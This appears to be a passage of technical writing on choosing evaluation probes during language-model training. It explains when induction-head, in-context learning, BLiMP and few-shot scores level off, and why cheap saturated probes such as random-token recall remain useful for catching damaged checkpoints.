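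The best head's prefix-matching score also levels off early, and changes above 0.9 indicate little about the model's abilities. Recall stays useful for longer if the researcher scores rare tokens separately. Longer sequences can also make the test harder, but they measure copying over a greater distance, so their scores belong on a separate curve.

The in-context learning score levels off because improvements in early and late loss cancel out, so making the test harder won't help. Measuring how much context helps the model predict tokens it can't copy from that context may still show changes that don't appear in the overall score.

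BLiMP's average can remain useful for longer. In Cheng and colleagues' models, it leveled off between 10 and 25 billion tokens. Once the average levels off, it is better to follow the individual paradigms on which the model still scores below comparable trained models.

Few-shot tasks are usually the most informative late in training, but scores on easy ones reach a ceiling too. Copying was among the first tasks to emerge in every model that Liu and colleagues tested, so it does little to distinguish checkpoints after the first 20 billion tokens. Translation and multistep arithmetic distinguish them for much longer. A suite therefore needs some tasks that the model can't do until late in the run, even though scores on them will stay flat for the first hundred billion tokens.

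A saturated probe is still worth running occasionally. Testing recall of random tokens takes almost no compute, and a sudden fall from 95% to 60% would clearly indicate a training problem or a damaged checkpoint. Running the probe at every fifth late checkpoint is enough to detect such a fall, and if the score drops, the checkpoints in between can be examined more closely.
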